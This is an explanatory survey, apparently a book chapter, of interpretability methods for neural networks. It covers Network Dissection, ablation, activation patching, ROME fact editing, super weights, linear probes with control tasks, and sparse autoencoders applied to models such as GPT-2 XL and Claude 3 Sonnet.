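In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to compare the units of image networks with a fixed list of concepts. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels marked the exact pixels. The networks were convolutional, so each unit applied the same weights at every position in an image and produced a map of activations.

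For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceeded, and marked the parts of each image where it did so. They then compared the marked areas with the areas that people had labelled as, say, lamps. The score was

area that is both marked and lamp ÷ area that is marked, lamp or both.

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps fill 1,000, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough, since 80 ÷ 1,920 is about 0.042. In that case, 92 percent of the pixels the unit marks are not part of a lamp. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors, but not which networks had more of them.

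The researchers also asked people to judge the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network trained here to recognise scenes, people had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for these units, and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. In some disagreements, more than one label could fit the same images. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

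Other researchers had reported that individual units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units. On that view, a unit that seems to detect lamps is no more special than any other direction in the space of activations. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the analysis. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

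As in the cat and dog example, the rotation kept all the information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the later layers of a network on rotated activations. The retrained network classified 51.7 percent of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9 percent for a network retrained without the rotation. Performance therefore doesn't depend on concepts lining up with units, although ordinary training had lined up many of them.

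This is good evidence against the view that all directions are equal, at least for these networks and concepts. But the control compared units only with random directions, so a carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better than any single unit. The method also misses any unit whose concept isn't on the list.

Training also affects how closely concepts line up with individual units. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to add colour to grey images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues also retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, and only 139 of the 256 units they examined kept the same label. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

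### Units that respond to unrelated things

Network Dissection labels each unit with only its best-matching concept, even when several concepts pass the threshold. Zhou and colleagues show one unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call both generalisations, which seems reasonable, since horses and dogs are four-legged animals and a jet's body is often a white ellipsoid.

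Other cases are harder to explain this way. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out whether these shared some subtle feature, they generated images that would strongly excite the unit. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, with no obvious common element. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and superposition is one possible reason for them. The unit's several meanings can't come from mixing up two sources, unlike the pulses recorded in response to Aniston and Bryant, because the researchers read its activation directly.

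If this unit is active, we have to look at other units to tell whether the image contains a cat or a car. So a network can have many units with clear labels and still represent some things in a distributed way.

### Labels written by language models

Large language models have far too many units for people to label. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to label all 307,200 units of this kind in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 pieces of text with a unit's activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the unit responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and asked it to predict the unit's activations on other text. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

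Recordings from the brain usually lack this kind of test, in which an explanation is written first and is then used to predict new responses. Most of the explanations did badly. Just over 1,000 units, about a third of one percent, had one that scored at least 0.8. But a low score doesn't prove that a unit has several meanings, because GPT-4 might have written a poor explanation or made poor predictions from a good one.

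Later systems improved on this procedure. In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce had a language model write 20 descriptions for each unit they labelled in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. They kept the description that a second, specially trained model could use to predict the unit's activations most accurately.

### The recent case for units

By then many researchers had concluded that units were the wrong things to study and had turned to sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the field gave up on units too early. In each layer of a language model, a block of units computes a long list of activations. The next weights mix these into a shorter list, which the block passes on. Earlier comparisons had used the shorter list, whose axes have no special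 role because the model doesn't apply a function to each entry separately.

Arora and colleagues studied the units themselves, using a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this difference, left the units with the largest contributions unchanged, and fixed the rest at their average activations. If the unchanged units are sufficient, the difference should remain. They also did the reverse, fixing only the units with the largest contributions, which should remove the difference if those units are necessary.

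About 200 units, in a model with more than 450,000, passed both tests almost perfectly. With the mixed lists, the researchers needed roughly a hundred times as many elements for similar results. The sets of units were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder features. Units also have the advantage of being the model's own activations, which the learned features only approximate.

The researchers then examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 units with large contributions. Using the automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. They could also make the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of their 50 questions by changing the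 activation of a single unit, whose description was the word "is" in text about state capitals.

These results show that units can be a good basis for finding what matters in a particular task, but not that each unit has one meaning. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 units partly because their descriptions made sense. One of the six groups, for the concept of a state, did not change the model's top answer in the Dallas example. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of units is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The same researchers automated more of this work in a follow-up, *ADAG* (2026).

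The unit for capitals has passed a stricter test than the Aniston cell, because changing it changed the model's answers. But 50 similar questions can't show what else the unit does across all the text the model can process. To show that it is local, researchers would have to decide which items count and then demonstrate that it helps represent only one of them. They can do this when they have a full list of the items, such as the features in a toy network or the tokens at a language model's output. Recordings from neurons in the brain and hidden units in large models have so far shown only selectivity.

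## Experiments that remove or edit parts of a network

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a network uses a particular part, such as a unit that responds to beds. In each, they change something inside the network and see what happens to its output.

Ablation switches off part of a network. If the network then does worse at a task, the part was contributing to it. Researchers usually switch a part off by holding its activation at zero, but they also hold it at its average or replace it with its value on an unrelated input. The choice can affect the result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that holding units at their average did more damage than holding them at zero.

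In activation patching, researchers disrupt the input so that the network gets the answer wrong, then restore one internal state to its value from an undisturbed run. If the network then gets the answer right, that state carried enough information to correct the error. Patching therefore tests whether restoring a part is sufficient to recover the answer, unlike ablation, which tests whether the part is necessary.

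Weight editing changes what a network has stored. If an edit changes one fact and leaves the others unchanged, the edited weights can control that fact. Researchers have often gone further and taken a successful edit as evidence that the network stored the fact in those weights.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They studied one network that recognised handwritten digits and two that recognised photographs, one with ten classes and one with a thousand. They measured each unit's selectivity as

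(a − b) ÷ (a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and b is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the ten-class photograph network it was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying them could be misleading. But they tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

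In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing single units changed accuracy on each class. One unit in a version of AlexNet that recognised 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Each class had 200 of the 73,000 test images, so the drop on youth hostels added only 46 errors. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

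Removing any part of the network would lower accuracy on some of the 365 classes by chance. As a control, the researchers rotated the activations and removed random directions instead of units, which reduced accuracy less on the worst-affected class. They also removed the ten units that mattered most to a class, one after another. This cut accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

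Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose removing a unit takes accuracy on one class from 100 percent to zero and affects nothing else. With 365 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.27 points. Removing a unit that lowers accuracy by half a point in every class does nearly twice as much overall damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units did no more overall damage than removing others, but found that a unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the worst damage to a single class.

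Averaging explains less in the ten-class networks, where losing a whole class could lower accuracy by up to ten points. Redundancy may be part of the reason there, since removing one of several units that respond to cats may do little, however selective that unit is. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study in which Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos when they removed single units, but found signs that selectivity helps when they removed many together. The networks also differed in their training. Morcos and colleagues normally used batch normalization in their photograph networks, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reduces the information about particular classes in individual units.

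*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) applied the class-by-class measure and found that it correlated only weakly with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant, so we can't identify the specialised units that matter by selectivity alone.

Ablation also can't show how well a network would have done if it had never developed such units. As *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training to make networks more or less selective. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that increasing selectivity made networks more robust to deliberate attacks, while reducing it made them more robust to naturally occurring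 distortions of the images.

### Tracing a fact through a language model

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block of units then processes each position separately. Both parts add their outputs to the position's hidden state, a list of numbers carried from layer to layer.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find out which of these states matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran the model three times:

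1. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. They kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

They repeated this for every position and layer, using 1,000 factual statements and the model GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers also found strong effects in states just before the answer, as expected, but the earlier site in the middle layers was new to them. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6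 for attention.

Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. This describes the average over many facts, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of individual facts don't show this division between feed-forward blocks and attention.

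### Editing the fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to change the model's facts at the place they had traced. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats part of a feed-forward block as a memory in which one list of numbers, the key, retrieves another, the value. The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the model has learned about it. They find a value that makes the model give the new answer, then calculate a change to the weights that links the key to this value and disturbs other associations as little as possible.

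We can make an edit of this kind to the four weights from the tensor product example, in which the agent cue, (0.6, 0.8), retrieves John and the patient cue retrieves Mary. Suppose we want the agent cue to retrieve Bill, (1, 0), instead of John, (1, 1). Only the second number has to change, so we leave the first row of weights alone and subtract the agent cue from the second:

(−0.2, 1.4) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

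The agent cue now retrieves Bill, and the patient cue still retrieves Mary, even though the edit changed two weights that each helped store both associations. So an edit that changes only one fact doesn't show that the fact was stored in weights of its own.

An edit has side effects when cues overlap. A third cue, (1, 0), overlaps with the agent cue by 0.6, so our edit also lowers by 0.6 the second number that this cue retrieves. ROME limits these side effects by accounting for how cues typically overlap, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text.

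"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After nearly every edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before the edits. Ordinary retraining of one layer reduced this figure to 40 percent.

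On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe editing GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travel there from Berlin, and it suggested places in Rome when prompted about nearby sights. This is close to the test missing from Ramsey and colleagues' argument against separate beliefs, since it adds one fact by making a small change to one trained network. A model can therefore gain a fact almost in isolation, but as the four weights show, it may still store that fact together with others.

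### What else an edit changes

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their editing method, ROME, changes a fact in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. By contrast, a person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also accept that one of Rome's landmarks is the Eiffel Tower.

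*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested whether edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B carried over to the reversed statement and to synonyms. Edits made with ROME scored much lower on both tests than on the edited statement itself. The paper concludes that such editing methods seem to change patterns of words, sometimes brittle ones, rather than factual knowledge.

An edit can leave the reversed statement unchanged, and it can also cause a model to produce false details related to the edited fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim fits the new profession, but it was not part of the edit.

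### Does the traced location predict where editing works?

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) explains that several later editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, also build on the finding that early and middle feed-forward blocks play the main role in recalling facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of the model's 28, and MEMIT edits a range of nearby layers. But tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

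The researchers scored each ROME edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers, there was almost no correlation between trace strength and edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

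When most edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or other editing methods. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise in the input, but tracing still explained only about 3 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

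They suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to a running total, so a change in one layer might override information from several others, even if the changed layer doesn't store the fact.

Hase and colleagues did not conclude that tracing is useless. It had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. But researchers use tracing to find which states carry information about a fact, and editing to find which weights can change the answer. Hase and colleagues noted that their results cover short factual statements in two fairly small models and might not apply to larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

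### Later layers that compensate

Researchers who ablate part of a network assume that they can learn what it does by seeing what goes wrong without it. But the rest of the network may respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers remove the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

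For most layers, removal did less damage than the layer's direct effect suggested, even though later layers also lost the information it supplied. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less.

Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost score at middle layers, where they were strongest. For example, if a layer normally adds 10 to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. This is the same problem of backup causes as Alice's two reasons for going to her office. McGrath and colleagues warned that a weak effect from ablation doesn't show that a part is unimportant. They didn't know why the model compensates. It was trained without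 dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units and might teach a network to cope without them.

Gradual decline under damage, which connectionists have often treated as a sign of distributed representation, is weak evidence for it because local representations can have backups too. If ten units respond only to someone's grandmother, losing one may make no noticeable difference, even though each has a single, clear content. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network withstood damage partly because different units represented the same features. Removing a single unit sometimes affected most classes, sometimes only a few, and sometimes none.

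A smooth decline in performance can also hide very uneven losses. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes removing up to 60 percent of the weights from three small language models and using sparse autoencoders to compare their features before and after. Rare features survived much better than common ones in nearly all the conditions tested. This suggests that damage spread over a whole model can affect some features far more than others, though the comparisons depend on how well the autoencoders recovered each model's features.

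### Single weights with large effects

In 2024, Yu and colleagues identified single weights in language models, which they called super weights, whose removal makes a model's predictions worse by orders of magnitude. Removing a large share of a model's other weights may do little harm.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would make a model as uncertain as it is about the next token. When they set the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for OLMo-7B to zero, its perplexity rose from under 10 to about 42,000. Four other models collapsed similarly. These figures may reflect the removal of several weights together, since the lists can include more than one per model.

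For five other models, the researchers had no such list and removed the largest weights instead. This had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight. The measured damage also depended on the choice of test, as it had for the bed unit. OLMo-7B answered 73.3 percent of four-choice science questions correctly before the damage and still answered 60.5 percent correctly afterward, because it only had to rank four given answers.

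A super weight's effect can be traced to a single weight, but it is hard to say what content that weight could have. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through the smaller OLMo-1B and found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes every time. Since these weights had the same kind of effect whatever the text was about, they probably don't store particular facts or concepts. Removing a weight can disrupt many of a network's abilities, but that doesn't mean the weight stores the information those abilities need.

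When the researchers trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 61 to 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 of the largest did no better. But when they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, leaving out the super weights, accuracy rose to 64 percent.

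## Decoding concepts from patterns across many units

We could recover cat and dog from the rotated code with two weighted sums because we knew the code in advance. In a trained network, researchers have to find the right weights from examples by training a classifier called a probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. We collect sentences of both kinds, label them, run them through the model and record the layer's activations. Then we train a small separate classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model unchanged. Finally, we test the classifier on new sentences.

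A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. The sum is 0.5, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 62 percent. If "plural" is correct, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 0.47. Doubling the weights and the constant would cut the loss to 0.31, but it would raise the loss on sentences the probe gets wrong. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimize the average loss.

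If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about number. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that failure shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point in the network, so the activations may still carry it in another form.

As with recordings, decoding a concept successfully doesn't show that the network uses the information. If all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the unit can't affect the output, but a probe can still read its activation. A flexible probe can also learn a distinction itself, which we then wrongly attribute to the network. For example, if the activations merely identify each word, a probe trained to separate nouns from verbs can memorise which words are usually nouns.

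### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a meaningless control task as well as a real one. In the real task, probes predicted each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

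| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as good at learning arbitrary labels. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence of how well ELMo represents grammar.

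Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe might be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes words easier to identify.

However, accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it fell substantially when the activations came from a random model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a probe's success is due to the probe alone.

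### When a decoded state is a representation

As Ramsey argued, an inner state has to do more than carry information to count as a representation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
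3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A successful probe is enough to show that the activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the two are equally common, we start with one bit of uncertainty about each subject. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations remove at least 0.8 bits of that uncertainty, and a better probe might show that they remove more.

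Testing whether the model uses the information is harder, because we don't know how later layers read it. Harding proposes taking every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as small linear probes, and changing the activations so that all the probes' predictions about the property become less certain. If a probe assigned "plural" a probability of 90 percent and now assigns it 50 percent, its uncertainty has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

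The change must leave other information intact, though. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the language model BERT correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". It may need information about which nouns are plural and which noun is the subject. If an intervention meant to erase the first also damages the second, we can't tell from BERT's mistakes which information it was using.

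Researchers often remove only the direction that one probe found. But if two units both carry the subject's number, a probe may read only the first, and removing that direction leaves the second intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects this shortcut as a test of whether the information is necessary. Its probes had easily passed the control test, but that doesn't show whether the network uses the information. On a task that required small networks to track parity (whether a count is odd or even), the probes were at least 99.97 percent accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of chance.

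Misrepresentation matters because we also want to explain errors. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. For this explanation to work, the activations must be able to indicate "verb" even when the word is a noun. If the explanation is correct, changing the activations to indicate "noun" should lead BERT to classify the sentence as grammatical.

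Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that they depend on a chosen task, which makes explanations based on them less general. It also drops the third criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can support success on a particular task. Still, tying a claim to a task seems sensible when the evidence comes from that task alone. If erasing information about grammatical number from BERT's activations makes it worse at choosing verbs, we don't yet know whether it uses the same activations when it translates or counts.

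### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concepts a researcher has thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find a network's features without labels. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Superposition allows more of these directions than units, so the autoencoder has to learn a long list of them, called a dictionary.

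It does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a wider layer with one unit for each feature. The strength of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features' directions dᵢ, each of length one:

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

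‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use any number of features to rebuild x, so the penalty favors activating a feature only when it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty.

Suppose a network has two units and a dictionary of three features, for French text, legal text and French legal text, and a passage from a French contract produces the activations (1.2, 1.6).

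| Feature | Encoder weights and constant | Result before ReLU | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −1), 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Legal | (−2, 1), 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| French legal | (1.25, 1.25), −1.5 | 2 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only the third feature is active. Twice its direction is (1.2, 1.6), so the reconstruction is perfect, and with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.2. Combining 1.2 of French and 1.6 of legal also reconstructs the activations perfectly, but the larger penalty makes the loss 0.28. Training therefore favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it.

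Both units in the original code helped represent French legal text, and each also represented other things, whereas a single unit represents it in the wider layer. A sparse autoencoder therefore redescribes a distributed code as an approximately local one. The network still uses the distributed code unless researchers replace it with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

### From a one-layer model to Claude

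In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward units. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The unit whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at units would have missed the feature. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, yielded a similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

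Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because Arabic characters are easy to identify. It missed the common prefix "al-", which a different feature responded to. They took no position on whether the model was really made of features or features were just a convenient way to describe it, though they thought the match between the two models suggested that features had some existence beyond a single model.

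Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer.

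The best-known feature was strongly active when text in several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version modified in this way (*Golden Gate Claude*).

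The feature's name is a little misleading, however. When the feature was only weakly active, the text was often about other bridges or tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the feature's activity is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this kind of worry by noting that strong activations affect the model most.

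Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active when a variable had the misspelled name "rihgt" in any of three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling occurred in ordinary English. The feature also affected Claude's output. Raising it made Claude report an error in correct code, and setting it far below zero made Claude predict the output faulty code would have given without the error.

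The dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the remaining features, roughly 12 million, were active at least once.

### One network, many dictionaries

If a network has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it ought to find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is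 quite generous, since it allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

Even so, the two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 features. The dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30 percent. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

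A defender could reply that the network has more real features than any one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample. The data don't fit this explanation if every feature is equally likely to be found. With a 42 percent chance of each feature turning up in each other run, only about 1 percent of the features in one dictionary would be missing from eight others. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent were missing. The explanation could still work if some features almost always turn up and a very long list of others rarely do, and the features that were active most often did tend to appear in all nine dictionaries. But a very long list of real, rarely found features is hard to distinguish from a list of arbitrary ways to divide up the activations.

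Overlap also depends on the method. It was higher with the sparsity penalty described above than with TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Longer training increased it, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of features were shared, but those results don't carry over to every dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that dictionaries can behave alike without containing the same features.

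Making the method more stable also wouldn't show whether the network uses the directions the method finds. A rule that forced every autoencoder to choose the same directions would produce perfect agreement whether or not the network used them.

Another problem is that a broad feature often splits into narrower ones as dictionaries grow. For example, a dictionary with only a French feature and a legal feature might gain one for French legal text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether this process leads to a complete list of basic features.

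In one test, researchers inserted features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others could replace features already there. In a second test, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in the large dictionary instead of on the network's activations. This autoencoder broke many of the directions down into combinations of more general features. For example, a feature for Einstein could be split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

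Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and features in large ones are often compounds. The Einstein feature could still help someone study how the network answers questions about physicists. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for basic units with another method.

Compounds can also hide the general features they contain. In our example, the French feature is inactive on a French contract because the combined feature is active instead. Similarly, a feature for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word, a problem known as absorption. Someone using the general feature to detect words beginning with L would unexpectedly miss "lion", although the network may represent that word's first letter just as it does for other words.

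### Random networks and simple baselines

Readable features are weaker evidence of what a network has learned than they seem. In a 2025 paper now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored automatic descriptions of the features, much as Bills and colleagues had done for units. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers.

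An autoencoder can find readable features, such as one for a particular word, even in a random network that has learned nothing. The network still turns different words into different activations, so the autoencoder can pick up structure that was already in the text. Like a control task, the experiment shows how much of a good result the method could get without any learning in the network.

The result from random networks mainly counts against judging a dictionary by its descriptions alone, and doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless. Two dictionaries can have equally good descriptions even if one has features only for words and the other has features for errors in code. Bricken and colleagues had also considered that their features might reflect only patterns in the text, so they tested what happened when they removed the features. A random network can't predict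 Arabic in the first place, so removing its features couldn't damage that ability.

If autoencoders had found the features a network really uses, we might expect those features to help with other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on dictionary features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. They made the tasks harder in ways that might favour readable features, such as providing few examples or mislabelling some. The dictionary probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

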